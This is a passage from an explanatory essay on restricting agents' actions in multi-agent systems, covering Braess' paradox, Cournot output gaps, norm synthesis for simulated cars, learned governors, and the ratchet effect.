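Their second test was a continuous version of Braess' paradox. Two agents each send one unit of traffic across the network and choose what share x of it to send over the link road and both narrow roads. The rest goes by a route that includes a wide road, which takes b minutes in any traffic. Agent 1's payoff is

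−4x₁² + (b − 5)x₁ − 4x₂ + 17

and agent 2's has the same form. The selfish choice is x = (b − 5)/8, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. For b between 5 and 9, however, the total payoff is highest when nobody uses the link. Without restrictions, the total falls from 34 at b = 5 to 32 at b = 9. With the program's restrictions, it stays at 34.

Trips get slower as the wide road does, even though the total stays constant, because the formula leaves out the delay to agents who use that road. If we calculate travel times from the roads themselves, each agent needs 9 minutes at b = 5. At b = 9, each needs 13 minutes with the restriction and 14 without. The restriction removes only the delay that the link causes.

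The restriction forbids every share between 0 and (b − 5)/4. At b = 7, this is half of the range. At b = 9, it is everything except 0 and 1, and the restriction saves only one minute in 14.

### The edges of a gap

In the Cournot market where each firm can make 0 to 108 units, each makes 36 if nobody intervenes. A cap of 27 raises their joint profit from 2,592 to 2,916 but forbids 75% of the range. The search program achieves the same result by forbidding only the outputs between 27 and 54, which are 25% of the range, and allowing larger ones.

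To see why this can work, suppose a firm's rival makes 27 units. The firm would earn the most by making 40.5, but that is forbidden. If it makes 27, it earns 27 × 54 = 1,458. If it makes 54, the price is lower and it earns 54 × 27, which is also 1,458. The firm gains nothing by producing above the forbidden range, so both firms making 27 is an equilibrium.

But the firm also loses nothing by jumping to 54. If it does, its rival's best response is 27. So if 27 and 54 are both allowed, one firm making 54 and the other 27 is also an equilibrium. The larger firm earns 1,458 and the smaller one 729, for a total of 2,187. Judged by its worst equilibrium, this rule is worse than no rule. A slightly wider gap solves the problem, because a firm that had to jump to 55 would earn only 1,430, so it stays at 27.

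| Forbidden outputs | Share of range | Equilibrium outputs | Worst joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36 and 36 | 2,592 |
| Everything above 27 | 75% | 27 and 27 | 2,916 |
| Between 27 and 54, with both ends allowed | 25% | 27 and 27, or 54 and 27 | 2,187 |
| Between 27 and 55, with both ends allowed | 26% | 27 and 27 | 2,916 |

Oesterle's thesis lists the extra equilibrium for gaps with exactly these proportions, but describes both firms making 27 as the only equilibrium under the best restriction. The formula for that restriction allows 54 and forbids 27. If the firms can only make whole units, one will make 54 and the other 26, for a joint profit of 2,240. The program's measured gain of 12.5% suggests that the gaps it produced in practice were wide enough. The same problem occurs in the continuous Braess game. At b = 7, agents are indifferent between a share of 0 and a share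 of 0.5, and if both choose 0.5 the total payoff is 30, below the 32.5 they get without a restriction.

The worst equilibrium also gets worse before the search reaches the good gap. The program extends the upper end of a gap only while one of the firms is producing there, so just before the upper end passes 54, the firms produce about 54 and 27, and their joint profit is close to 2,187. A quicker search that discarded a candidate as soon as its score dropped would never reach 2,916. SOAR reaches it because it keeps developing bad candidates along with good ones.

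Most of the freedom that the gap preserves has little value. A firm may make 80 units under the gap but not under the cap, yet it would earn more by making 55, whatever its rival does. The outputs just above the gap could matter if the rival stopped producing. The remaining firm would then want to make 54 units, and it could make 55 under the gap but only 27 under the cap.

### When a restricted game still has an equilibrium

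The program's guarantee depends on every restricted game having a pure equilibrium. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) examines when equilibria still exist if agents can't use all their strategies, for example because a robot has a broken motor. A fault and a governor that remove the same strategies have the same effect on whether an equilibrium exists.

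For one-round games, they prove that an equilibrium exists if each agent's set of allowed strategies is convex and includes its own edges. A set is convex if any blend of two allowed strategies is also allowed. When agents choose from a finite list of actions and may randomise, deleting actions always leaves a convex set, so rock-paper-scissors still has its random equilibrium after the governor forbids staying out.

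When a firm picks a single output, however, a set that allows 20 and 60 but forbids 40 is not convex, because 40 lies halfway between them. The proof of the theorem builds on a result for games in which each agent's payoff is a concave function of its own choice, so the curve never bends upwards. Cournot profits have this form. A cap therefore always leaves a pure equilibrium, because the allowed outputs form one unbroken range. The theorem does not guarantee one if the restriction leaves a gap in that range.

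The Cournot game keeps a pure equilibrium when the governor forbids a single interval but allows its endpoints. Some other games with equally simple payoffs do not. Suppose two agents each pick a number from 0 to 1. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants the two numbers to add up to 1, so both settle on 0.5. If the governor forbids the numbers strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, no allowed pair is stable. When the first agent picks 0.4, the second picks 0.6, the first then moves up to 0.6, the second moves down to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. A cap at 0.4 would have left a stable outcome, with both choosing 0.4.

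In games with several states, a convex set of allowed strategies does not guarantee an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso construct a game where each player must choose actions with the same probabilities in every state. The allowed strategies form a convex set, but the game has no equilibrium. They also prove that an equilibrium exists if the limits apply to each state separately, the allowed set in each state is convex, and later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. A governor that deletes actions from a finite list state by state meets the first two conditions, provided the agents can see which state they are in and may randomise. If the agents can't tell some states apart, they have to behave the same way in those states, so the guarantee no longer applies.

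### Which roads to close

The search problem is larger for road closures. Youn and colleagues tested closing each of 246 street segments in Boston, one at a time. Testing every pair would have taken 30,135 calculations, and testing every combination about 10⁷⁴. Even a program that can calculate the equilibrium of any one network could not test that many combinations.

In a doctoral thesis on selfish routing, Roughgarden studied how to design networks that perform well when every user picks their own route. The thesis includes efficient methods with guaranteed performance, but also proofs that it is hard even to get close to the best design. *On the severity of Braess's paradox* (2006) is subtitled "designing networks for selfish users is hard". In a related model, where a trip's delay equals the delay on its slowest road, it is NP-hard even to recognise whether a network has the paradox.

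A city can still test closures one at a time and keep those that help. This may miss good combinations, much as a search that rejected every step that made things worse would miss the good gap in the Cournot market. In Oesterle's double network, one closure lengthened trips on its own but shortened them when combined with a second.

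## Learning restrictions by counting what agents do

SOAR searches for a good restriction using every agent's payoffs. The operator of a trading platform doesn't know what its traders want, and the traders have good reasons to keep that secret. The operator could infer their payoffs from their behaviour and then search as before, or it could predict what they will do and forbid actions that are likely to lead to bad outcomes. Oesterle's first learning method, published in 2021 under the name Pernpeintner, takes the second approach.

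### Why actions do not reveal goals

Oesterle argues against inferring goals with an example. Two agents, X and Y, each choose 0 or 1 in every round. The system starts in state A. It stays there if their choices differ and moves to state B if they match. An observer sees three rounds:

| Round | X's choice | Y's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The system stays in A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | The system stays in A |
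| 3 | 0 | 0 | The system moves to B |

In round 2, X switched from 1 to 0. X may have wanted to stay in A, expected Y to switch to 1, and switched too so that their choices would still differ. Or X may have wanted to reach B and tried 0 because 1 had not worked, but Y switched at the same time. The record fits both explanations, although X's goals in them are opposites.

The problem is general in inverse game theory, which infers players' payoffs from how they play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that even perfect knowledge of equilibrium play does not determine the payoffs, because several payoff functions explain the same play. It therefore estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) reports that this set can be infinite and unbounded if agents try too few of their actions.

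Agents always play c in both the table game, where forbidding c helps, and the game where forbidding it backfired. A governor that sees only actions cannot tell these games apart, so it cannot tell whether forbidding c will help or do harm. It could learn more by experimenting. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies a principal that changes the game by making payments that depend on what the agents do, and asks whether their reactions reveal their payoffs. A governor that only restricts actions cannot make such payments.

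Pernpeintner avoids the problem by choosing an objective that depends only on the state of the system, such as keeping the heating off while a window is open. The governor then has to predict what the agents will do, but not why, so it can't pursue social welfare, which depends on the hidden payoffs.

### From counts to bans

The method's test case is a smart home described by seven yes-or-no variables: whether it is day, whether anyone is home, and the settings of the window, blinds, heating, lights and alarm. That makes 128 possible states. Each round, an agent can change one of the last five variables or do nothing, so it has six actions. If several agents change the same variable in the same round, it flips only once. The governor knows how the home responds to every combination of actions. It assigns a cost of 1 to any state with the window open and the heating on, and 0 to every other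 state.

The governor then works as follows:

1. Keep a counter for each agent, state and action. After every round, add 1 to the counter for what each agent did in that state.
2. When a state comes up, divide each agent's counts by their total to estimate how likely each action is. If the state has never come up before, treat all actions as equally likely.
3. Multiply the agents' probabilities to get the probability of every combination of actions. Multiply this by the cost of the state that the combination leads to.
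4. Add up the results. If the sum is no higher than a threshold α, allow all the actions that remain.
5. Otherwise, find the action whose combinations have the highest summed cost. Forbid it, delete its combinations from the sum and go back to step 4. The governor may never forbid doing nothing.

Oesterle gives counts for a short run with three agents. The home has twice been in a certain state with the window open and the heating on. Agent 1 changed the blinds both times. Agent 2 changed the window once and the lights once, and agent 3 changed the blinds once and the lights once. The next state will be bad unless an agent changes the window or the heating. Only agent 2 has done so in this state, and only half the time, so the expected cost is 0.5. The obvious remedy is to forbid agent 2 to change the lights, since, judging by the record, it would then probably close the window.

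Each ban applies to an individual agent, so two agents in the same home at the same moment can face different rules because of what each has done before. SOAR, by contrast, searches for uniform restrictions.

### What the counts assume

Multiplying the agents' probabilities is correct only if their actions within a round are independent. Oesterle justifies independence by assuming that agents communicate only by watching each other act, so a reaction takes at least one round. But agents can also coordinate through a shared timetable. Suppose the window is closed and the heating is off. In half the rounds that start this way, agent 1 opens the window while agent 2 does nothing, and in the other half, agent 2 turns on the heating while agent 1 does nothing. They never act at the same time, yet multiplying the probabilities estimated from the counts gives a one-in-four chance that they will.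 If both agents instead acted in the same half of the rounds, the estimate would still be one in four, and the governor would underestimate the risk.

The method also assumes that forbidding one action doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Under this assumption, an agent that changes the window twice as often as the lights would still do so after the governor forbids it to change the blinds. This is doubtful for agents with goals. Somebody who is cold and isn't allowed to turn on the heating is more likely to close the window than to switch on the alarm, however often they did each in the past.

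The assumption also rules out the benefit of a ban in Braess' paradox, where the ban pushes agents towards actions they had been avoiding. In the table game, the counters for a and b stay at zero as long as both agents play c, so the counts can't be used to predict that banning c would lead both to play b. Counting can keep a system out of bad states, but it can't find a better equilibrium that the agents haven't yet played.

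The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents. With n agents and k actions each, there are kⁿ combinations of actions, and Oesterle puts the worst-case running time on the order of n² × kⁿ⁺². Six actions give 36 combinations for two agents, 7,776 for five and about 60 million for ten. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of counters. The governor repeats the calculation from scratch every round, so an agent's permitted actions can change abruptly. Pernpeintner adds on a conference poster that the method suits only a fixed set of agents, because what the governor learns about one agent doesn't carry over to a new one.

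### The smart-home experiment

Pernpeintner simulated homes with two, three and five agents for 100 rounds and averaged ten runs of each. Every agent followed a fixed policy chosen at random. In one version, the agent always took the same action in a given state, while in the other it drew its action from fixed probabilities. The threshold was 1.5/kⁿ, which is about 0.042 for two agents and 0.0002 for five.

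Homes without a governor had the window open and the heating on about 25% of the time, which is also the share of all possible states with that combination. With a governor, the share was substantially lower in every setting and kept falling during the run. The degree of restriction also fell, so the governor got better results with fewer bans. The benefit tended to shrink as the number of agents grew. Oesterle suspects that with more agents, the probabilities spread over so many combinations that no dangerous one stands out, but did not test this.

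The governor improved the outcome even when agents followed random policies and so almost certainly had no consistent preferences to discover. This supports the claim that the governor doesn't need to know what agents want. These agents are also the easiest to predict by counting, because they never changed their habits in response to a ban. Oesterle doesn't specify what an agent with one fixed action per state does when the governor forbids that action.

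Comparing the governor with a fixed rule would be a harder test than comparing it with no governor. In any safe state, forbidding everyone a single action is enough to keep the home safe. The rule could ban turning on the heating if the window is open, ban opening the window if the heating is on, and use either ban if the window is closed and the heating is off. This gives a degree of restriction of 1/6. The governor could impose the rule from the first round, since it already knows how the home responds. Counting is therefore worthwhile only if it needs fewer bans than the fixed rule, and the experiment didn't compare the two.

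The fall in the degree of restriction may also be partly an artefact of how the governor counts actions. It doesn't distinguish between what agents do under its bans and what they do freely. While an action is forbidden, its count stays the same and the counts of other actions grow, so its estimated probability falls until the governor lifts the ban, even if the agent would take the action at the first opportunity. The effect may have been small here because most states come up only a few times in 100 rounds, but it would grow in longer runs. The governor could correct for it by recording which actions were allowed each time.

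### A harmless action that the method forbids first

A theorem states that, if the expected cost of everybody doing nothing is within the threshold α, the method brings the computed cost down to α or less. It also states that the resulting restriction is minimal, meaning that the governor could not allow any more actions and still meet the threshold. Oesterle adds that, when bad states cost 1 and all others cost 0, α is an upper bound on the probability of ending up in a bad state. The algorithm as printed in the thesis does bring the computed cost below α, but a calculation with two agents shows that the other two claims are false.

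Agent 1 does nothing with probability 0.1, plays a with 0.45 and plays c with 0.45. Agent 2 does nothing with probability 0.4 and plays b with 0.6. The outcome is bad exactly when agent 1 plays a or c, so what agent 2 does makes no difference. The expected costs are:

| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 does nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 0.18 | 0.27 |
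| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The total is 0.9, the true risk. The summed cost is 0.54 for b and 0.45 each for a and c, so the governor forbids b first. Action b is harmless, but agent 2 plays it often, usually while agent 1 is causing trouble.

Deleting the column for b leaves a computed cost of 0.36, so the method stops there if the threshold is 0.4. But agent 2 now does nothing in every round, and agent 1 still plays a or c 90% of the time. The true risk is still 0.9, more than twice the supposed upper bound.

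If the threshold is 0.1, the method goes on to forbid a and then c, and the computed cost falls to 0. Agent 1 can now only do nothing. All of b's cost came from combinations with a or c, so b could be allowed again without raising the total. The method never rechecks forbidden actions, so the restriction is not minimal. The proof relies on the false assumption that an action forbidden early must still have at least as high a cost as one forbidden later.

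The risk bound fails because the method drops the probability of a forbidden action, even though the agent will do something else instead. Oesterle notes that the remaining probabilities need rescaling to add up to 1, but the printed algorithm doesn't rescale them.

The smart home has the same problem. Suppose two agents start with the window open and the heating on, and the governor has no observations yet. It treats all six actions as equally likely and forbids both agents from changing the blinds, lights or alarm. The only bad combination left is both agents doing nothing. The governor still gives this a probability of 1/36, or 0.028, which is below the threshold of 0.042. But each agent now has only three actions, so if those are equally likely, the true risk is 1/9, or 0.111.

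In Oesterle's example with three agents, the method could choose the wrong ban. Agent 1's changes to the blinds have a summed cost of 0.5, the same as agent 2's changes to the lights. If the governor breaks the tie by forbidding agent 1 to change the blinds, the computed cost drops to 0, because agent 1 has never done anything else in this state. But the window stays open as often as before, unless agent 1 starts changing the window or the heating instead.

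Two changes repair the method. After each removal, the governor should rescale every agent's remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then recalculate the total. Once the total is within the threshold, it should try allowing each forbidden action again, and keep it allowed if the total stays within the threshold. In the two-agent example, with either threshold, the governor would still start by forbidding b. It would then find that the risk was still 0.9, forbid a and c, and finally allow b again.

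The governor should keep trying to allow forbidden actions until no attempt succeeds. At that point, it could not safely allow any single forbidden action, although allowing two agents' actions together might still be safe. It also needs to guess what an agent will do when that agent's record contains only forbidden actions, which it could do by starting every counter at 1 instead of 0. Sometimes no restriction can meet the threshold. In the smart home with the window open and the heating on, bans cannot reduce the risk below 1/9 at the start, because both agents are always allowed to do nothing.

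The experiment's results are still valid because they come from the states that the simulated homes actually reached. But an operator can't rely on an α of 0.01 to give a 1% risk.

### Norms learned from collisions

Another line of research also derives rules from observed behaviour, but starts from failures. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) presents IRON, a program that writes traffic rules for simulated cars. These rules are norms, which the cars can break, and IRON uses the violations to find out which are necessary.

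The cars drive through a junction of two roads on a 19 × 19 grid. Each car sees the three squares to its left, in front and to its right, and a norm tells it to stop when it sees a certain pattern there. IRON starts without any norms and repeats these steps:

1. When two cars collide, look at what the cars could see just before and create a norm against moving in that situation.
2. When cars obey a norm, check whether they collide anyway. The fewer collisions there are, the higher the norm's effectiveness.
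3. When cars break a norm, check whether they collide. The more collisions there are, the higher the norm's necessity.
4. Merge related norms that all score well into a more general one. Split up or drop norms that score badly.

IRON's effectiveness and necessity scores are running averages between 0 and 1 that give collisions extra weight. For effectiveness, a collision counts five times as much as a success, so if cars obey a norm ten times and collide in one of those cases, the new evidence is 9/(9 + 5), or about 0.64. For necessity, a violation that ends in a collision counts twice as much as a harmless one. IRON merges norms only if they score reliably above 0.6, and drops a norm if either score stays below 0.2.

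Morales and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which cars ignored the norms 30% of the time. Every run reached a stable set of norms that prevented all collisions among cars that obeyed them. Average effectiveness was about 90% and average necessity about 73%. In a typical run, the first collision happened at time step 13 and the set of norms became stable at step 3,349. By then, IRON had tried 16 norms and reduced them to four.

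One of the four rules tells a car to stop when a car on its left is heading across its path. Its necessity is 0.90, so breaking it usually ends in a crash. Another tells a car to stop when a car directly ahead is going the same way. Its necessity is only 0.33, because the car ahead normally moves on in time. A cruder test that dropped every rule whose violation is usually harmless would have dropped this one, but the junction is not completely safe without it.

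Traffic also flowed better under the norms than with traffic lights. A trip that would take 19 time steps without stops took about 27 under IRON's norms and 46 with lights that let one lane through at a time. Neither system had collisions when cars obeyed. IRON found a stable set of norms in every run when cars broke the norms no more than half the time. It succeeded less often at higher violation rates, and never at rates above 80%.

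IRON also can't determine which of several norms mattered in a collision, so it counts the collision against all of them. In the two-agent example, it would classify b as dangerous as long as agent 1 kept playing a or c. But IRON keeps testing its norms, so once a and c had become rare, breaking a norm against b would hardly ever coincide with a bad outcome, and IRON could drop the norm. Agents can't break a hard constraint, so a governor has to lift a ban from time to time to get the same evidence.

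IRON only has to detect a collision after it happens, whereas the counting method requires knowing in advance where every combination of actions leads. IRON's norms also apply to any car that detects the pattern, including one that has just arrived. But IRON can't write a norm until a collision has happened, which is fine in a simulation but would be a poor way to write rules for real cars.

### When one of two rules is enough

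A short list of norms can still forbid a lot. SIMON, the successor to IRON, usually ended up with five general norms that stood for 18 specific prohibitions, and not all of them were needed. Its norms required cars to give way both to the left and to the right. When two cars meet at a right angle, one has the other on its left and the other has it on its right, so both have to stop, although one stopping would be enough.

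*Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2015) introduces another program, LION, to remove such duplicates. It checks situations in which a different norm applies to each of two cars. The two norms are substitutable if the cars collide only when both break their norms, and complementary if the cars avoid a collision only when both obey.

For each pair of norms, LION keeps separate records of what happens when both cars obey, when only the first does and when only the second does. Once it has at least 20 observations of each kind, it checks whether obeying one norm prevents collisions about as well as obeying both. If so, it treats the norms as substitutable and drops one. When choosing which to drop, it keeps a norm that is complementary to some other norm. If that doesn't decide the choice, it drops the one whose removal would break up fewer general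 norms.

Morales and colleagues ran LION and SIMON 200 times each, again with cars breaking norms 30% of the time. In 96% of its runs, LION arrived at norms that forbade only part of what SIMON's most common set forbade. Compared with that set, LION's norms had on average:

| Measure | Change with LION |
|---|---|
| Substitutable pairs | 90% fewer |
| Specific prohibitions | 21% fewer |
| Effectiveness | 2.7% higher |
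| Necessity | 11% higher |
| Simplicity | 28% lower |
| Time to reach a stable set | 28% longer |

The cars gained freedom without losing safety, but they had more complicated norms to follow. A car can obey "give way to the left" by checking one side, but it must check more squares to obey a norm with exceptions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz found the same conflict between freedom and simplicity in their ring of stations, where no law was both minimal and simple.

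LION compares norms only in pairs, and neither program guarantees the smallest possible set of norms. A guarantee would require a lot of computation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a proof that finding even a single conditional norm that correctly separates good from bad records of behaviour is NP-complete. Revising existing norms as little as possible is just as hard.

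## Training a governor by trial and error while agents adapt

Reinforcement learning can work without knowing in advance where actions lead, which the counting method requires. A reinforcement learner observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It starts out acting more or less at random and gradually makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner aims for the highest total reward over time, so it can learn to accept a poor result now for better ones later. For example, a program can learn to play a video game this way from only the screen and the score.

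### The governor as a learner

In Oesterle's second learning method, the governor is a reinforcement learner. Its action is to choose an allowed set, its reward is the score on its objective, and its environment is everything else, including the agents. After each round, it uses its reward to adjust its policy, and the agents may adjust theirs too. The restrictions it learns depend on what each agent observes.

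Write R for the sets the governor announces, π for the agents' policies, o for their observations and δ for the environment's response to their actions. The governor then faces an environment that responds like this:

δ′(s, R) = δ(s, π(o, R))

The governor sees the state s, its own choice R, and the state that follows. It doesn't need to know π or δ, or to make the counting method's assumptions about how agents behave. In the table game, it can try banning c and see the total rise from 2 to 4.

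The governor has to try different allowed sets, and an agent with k actions has 2ᵏ of them, counting the empty set. The governor also needs a set for every situation, so 10 actions and two situations already give more than a million possible policies.

A neural network can represent this choice compactly, with one yes-or-no output per action. This works well if each ban has roughly the same effect regardless of the other bans, but less well if bans interact, as closures do in the double road network.

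### The dining diplomats

In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues tested the method on a game they call the dining diplomats' problem. The agents sit in a circle, and in each round every agent plays one of k cards. Each agent sees only its own card and its two neighbours' cards. The governor sees all the cards and scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

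They compared three systems:

- **Ungoverned.** There is no governor. An agent earns 1 when its card matches both its neighbours' cards.
- **"Fully controlled".** There is a governor, and the agents have the same reward as the governor, so they earn 1 only when the whole table matches.
- **Governed.** There is a governor, and the agents earn 1 for matching their neighbours.

Agents and governor all learned with the same standard algorithm. Each system had ten runs of five million steps at each of four sizes.

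| Size | Agents | Cards | Ungoverned | "Fully controlled" | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5 | 3 | Good, not perfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Small | 10 | 5 | Struggled | Good | Good |
| Medium | 15 | 7 | No reward | About half the governed score | Best of the three |
| Large | 20 | 10 | No reward | No reward | Some reward in four of ten runs |

In those four runs at the largest size, all 20 cards matched in more than 15–20% of the rounds. Results varied a lot between runs, so the averages are a poor guide to any single run.

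Oesterle and colleagues conclude that the governor learned to leave the agents some freedom, and that it received a much higher reward by doing so than it would have with full control.

### Did freedom beat control?

A governor that takes full control and allows everyone only card 1 gets a perfect score at every size, from the first round on. Both governors could have done this, but neither found it at the larger sizes.

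The name "fully controlled" is misleading, because that system's governor had exactly the same powers as the other one. Oesterle and colleagues report that the two governors restricted agents about equally. At the medium size, the governor in the "fully controlled" system still left agents several cards because it had not learned which one to prescribe.

What did differ was the agents' reward. Suppose that all agents pick cards independently and at random. We can then calculate how often each kind of reward would turn up by luck:

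| Size | The whole table matches | An agent matches both neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1 round in 81 | 1 in 9 |
| Small | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 25 |
| Medium | 1 in 680 billion | 1 in 49 |
| Large | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100 |

A reinforcement learner can't improve until it has received some reward. At the largest size, agents that earn something only when the whole table matches would practically never see a reward in five million steps. Agents that earn something for matching their neighbours would see one every hundred rounds or so, and every local match brings the table closer to a full one. (The agents' choices are not really independent, since a shared restriction pushes them towards the same cards. That may be how the "fully controlled" system managed to score at the medium size.)

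So the experiment mainly shows the value of agents that can tell when they are getting something right locally. A test of freedom against control would have to keep the agents' reward the same while changing the governor's powers.

The degree of restriction is also weak evidence that the governor learned to balance restriction against freedom. It was about 50% in the successful runs at the largest size, but a governor with a random initial policy already forbids about half of all actions before training.

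The comparison with the ungoverned system is cleaner, because the agents have the same reward in both. The governor clearly helped at the medium and large sizes, but it's less clear that it helped because it learned. A fixed ban on five of the ten cards would raise an agent's chance of matching both neighbours from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25, and Oesterle and colleagues did not compare their governor with such a rule.

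Whether local knowledge justifies freedom also depends on what the agents want. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) gives a simple model of this. An agent knows the right action, a number θ between 0 and 1, but would prefer θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal, who plays the governor's part, doesn't know θ and loses the square of the distance between θ and the action taken. The principal loses at most b² if it lets the agent choose freely, and at most 1/4 if it allows only the action 1/2. Full freedom is therefore safer when the bias is below 1/2, and no freedom is safer when it is above. No other deterministic rule has a better worst case. The diplomats have almost no bias, since agents that all match their neighbours give the governor exactly what it wants. Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' and governor's objectives were strongly correlated, and leave conflicting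 objectives to future work.

They also tried to make the governor ban less by subtracting from its reward a penalty proportional to the degree of restriction. The governor dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training and later introduced new, more effective ones. But its score was much lower, even before subtracting the penalty, and many runs never earned any reward, even in small games. One would expect this when rewards are rare, because as long as the table never matches, only the penalty varies, and the governor learns to allow everything. In a larger game, that makes a match even less likely. Adding the penalty only after the governor had learned to score might avoid the problem, but they do not report trying this.

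### A moving target

Standard proofs that a reinforcement learner will find a good policy assume that its environment responds in the same way throughout. The governor's environment contains the agents, so it meets this condition only if their policies stay fixed. Some proofs allow the environment to change, but only within a limit that a governor of black-box agents cannot enforce. Oesterle expects the method to do better with agents that change little, such as self-driving cars whose behaviour a regulator has certified.

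Agents also adapt to the governor's own decisions. Suppose the governor lifts the cap, as a trial, in the Cournot market where each firm makes 27 units. If each firm always responds to its rival's previous output, both jump to 40.5 units, drop to 33.75, rise to about 37, and gradually settle at 36. Their joint profit falls from 2,916 to 2,187, rises to 2,734, falls to 2,506, and eventually settles at 2,592. The governor would therefore underestimate the eventual profit if it judged the change by the first round, and overestimate it if it judged by the second.

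Waiting for agents to settle gives the governor better information about each rule but lets it test fewer rules. If the diplomats needed 10,000 steps to adjust to each new rule, a run of five million steps could test only 500 rules, fewer than the 1,023 sets available for a single situation with 10 cards.

Researchers who train simulated governments to set taxes have the same difficulty. In *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), the government keeps each decision for a fixed number of steps while simulated households respond, then learns from those steps as if they were one. A governor that sets restrictions could use the same schedule.

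Learned restrictions can strongly affect agents that adapt. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker to hurt a poker player by removing its options, the opposite of a governor's aim. The player was also a learning program, and the attacker adjusted its choice of removals once after every 500 hands of the player's training. In a simplified game with six cards, the player lost about 0.1 per hand with all its options, 1.03 when options disappeared at random, and 2.32 when the attacker removed options in the same number of situations. In a larger version, longer training under the removals did not help the player recover.

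Using only the betting and the public card, without seeing the player's private card, the attacker raised the loss to 1.71, compared with 0.98 for random removal in that test. This is encouraging for a governor that relies on public information, although the governor's task is harder because a helpful ban has to move several agents to a better equilibrium, while removing a player's best option hurts that player directly.

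Bans can also stop the learning that would show they were mistakes. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an agent that extracts rules from its own behaviour and then blocks every action that breaks them. When a rule leaves only one action, the agent always takes it. The learning algorithm works by changing the probabilities of actions, so it has nothing to adjust, and the agent never collects the data that would prove the rule wrong. The same would happen to agents under a governor that allows them only one action per situation. If the governor later lifted the ban, they would have to resume learning from where they were before it.

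### Restrictions as another player

Oesterle and Tim Grams built software for experiments of this kind, called DRAMA, and described it in the 2024 paper *DRAMA at the PettingZoo*. PettingZoo is a widely used program library in which learning agents take turns in a shared environment. DRAMA adds a restrictor, an extra player whose moves are restrictions. Before each agent's turn, the restrictor chooses a set of allowed actions, which the agent receives along with its observation. By default, the restrictor observes the full state, and its reward is the sum of the agents' payoffs. Existing learning algorithms can train the restrictor because it is a player like any other.

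The restrictor can also choose from a short list of ready-made restrictions. This avoids the 2ᵏ problem, provided the list includes a good restriction.

For continuous actions, DRAMA offers three ways to describe what is allowed:

- A union of intervals, such as outputs from 0 to 27 and from 55 to 108.
- A row of equally wide buckets, each open or closed.
- A test that accepts or rejects any given action, which can express shapes such as "all points within a circle".

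DRAMA turns intervals and buckets into the fixed-length lists that most learning algorithms need. It can't do this with a test, and agents that use these algorithms can't read one.

Oesterle demonstrates the software on three tasks. In the Cournot game, the restrictor waits until the firms' outputs have settled, uses them to estimate the market's price and cost figures, and then imposes the restriction derived from theory, which sharply raises both firms' profits. Waiting lets the restrictor avoid working from outputs that are still changing, but it calculates the restriction from a known formula rather than finding it by trial and error.

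In the second task, the obstacle field, restrictions helped an agent reach its goal much more often. A program worked out the forbidden directions from the positions of the obstacles, so only the agent was learning.

The restrictor does learn in the third task, where it decides which of the five roads in a version of Braess' network to open, based on current travel times. Over 500,000 training steps, it learned to close the link, which cut trips from about 17 time steps to about 15, the best possible for this network.

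This shows that a learner can find the right closure without being told how traffic works, but the task was easy. Only 15 combinations of open roads connect the start to the destination, so a city could have tried each in turn. The drivers also followed a fixed rule, always taking the route that was fastest at the time. Because they never changed how they reacted to closures, the test left out the main difficulty of governing agents that learn.

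Work on other kinds of governors has similar limits. Babak Heydari has published a series of studies on training a central manager to steer autonomous units it can't command.

*Brittle by Design?* (2026) reviews this work by Chen, Heydari and colleagues and points out that their managers learn in abstract settings such as grid worlds and random networks.

### Agents with a reason to hide

The agents in these experiments react to the current rules without considering how their behaviour will affect future rules. An agent that does consider this may hold back on purpose.

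Suppose a delivery platform can set a minimum number of parcels that each courier must deliver on any day they work. The platform wants as many deliveries as possible. A courier who delivers y parcels earns y, minus the cost of the effort, which is y²/20 for a fast courier and y²/12 for a slow one. Without a minimum, a fast courier delivers 10 parcels and a slow one 6. A fast courier breaks even at 20 parcels and a slow one at 12. Couriers who would lose money stay at home.

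On day 1 there is no minimum, and the platform watches. On day 2 it sets each courier's minimum at the break-even point that matches what it saw. A fast courier can work normally on day 1 or pretend to be slow:

| Fast courier | Parcels, day 1 | Parcels, day 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 10 | 20 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Pretends to be slow | 6 | 12 | 4.2 + 4.8 = 9 |

Pretending costs the courier 0.8 on day 1 and brings in 4.8 on day 2. The platform gets 18 parcels instead of 30.

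Fast couriers can get a lower minimum by delivering as few parcels as slow ones on day 1, even if the platform knows they are doing it. If every courier delivers 6 parcels that day, the platform can't tell which ones are fast. With a minimum of 12, every courier delivers 12, whereas with a minimum of 20, the fast couriers deliver 20 and the slow ones stay at home. If more than 40% of couriers are slow, the lower minimum brings in more parcels, so the platform chooses it and the fast couriers only have to deliver 12.

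Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance permanently raises the target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described using current performance to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analysed a planner who pays a firm for its output over two periods and can't promise in advance how the second period's terms will depend on the first. Only the firm knows how productive it is. A productive firm weighs the profit it loses by producing too little now against what it gains from easier terms later. Depending on the balance, it hides its productivity always, never, or some of the time. Hiding it only some of the time keeps low output partly believable as a sign of low productivity.

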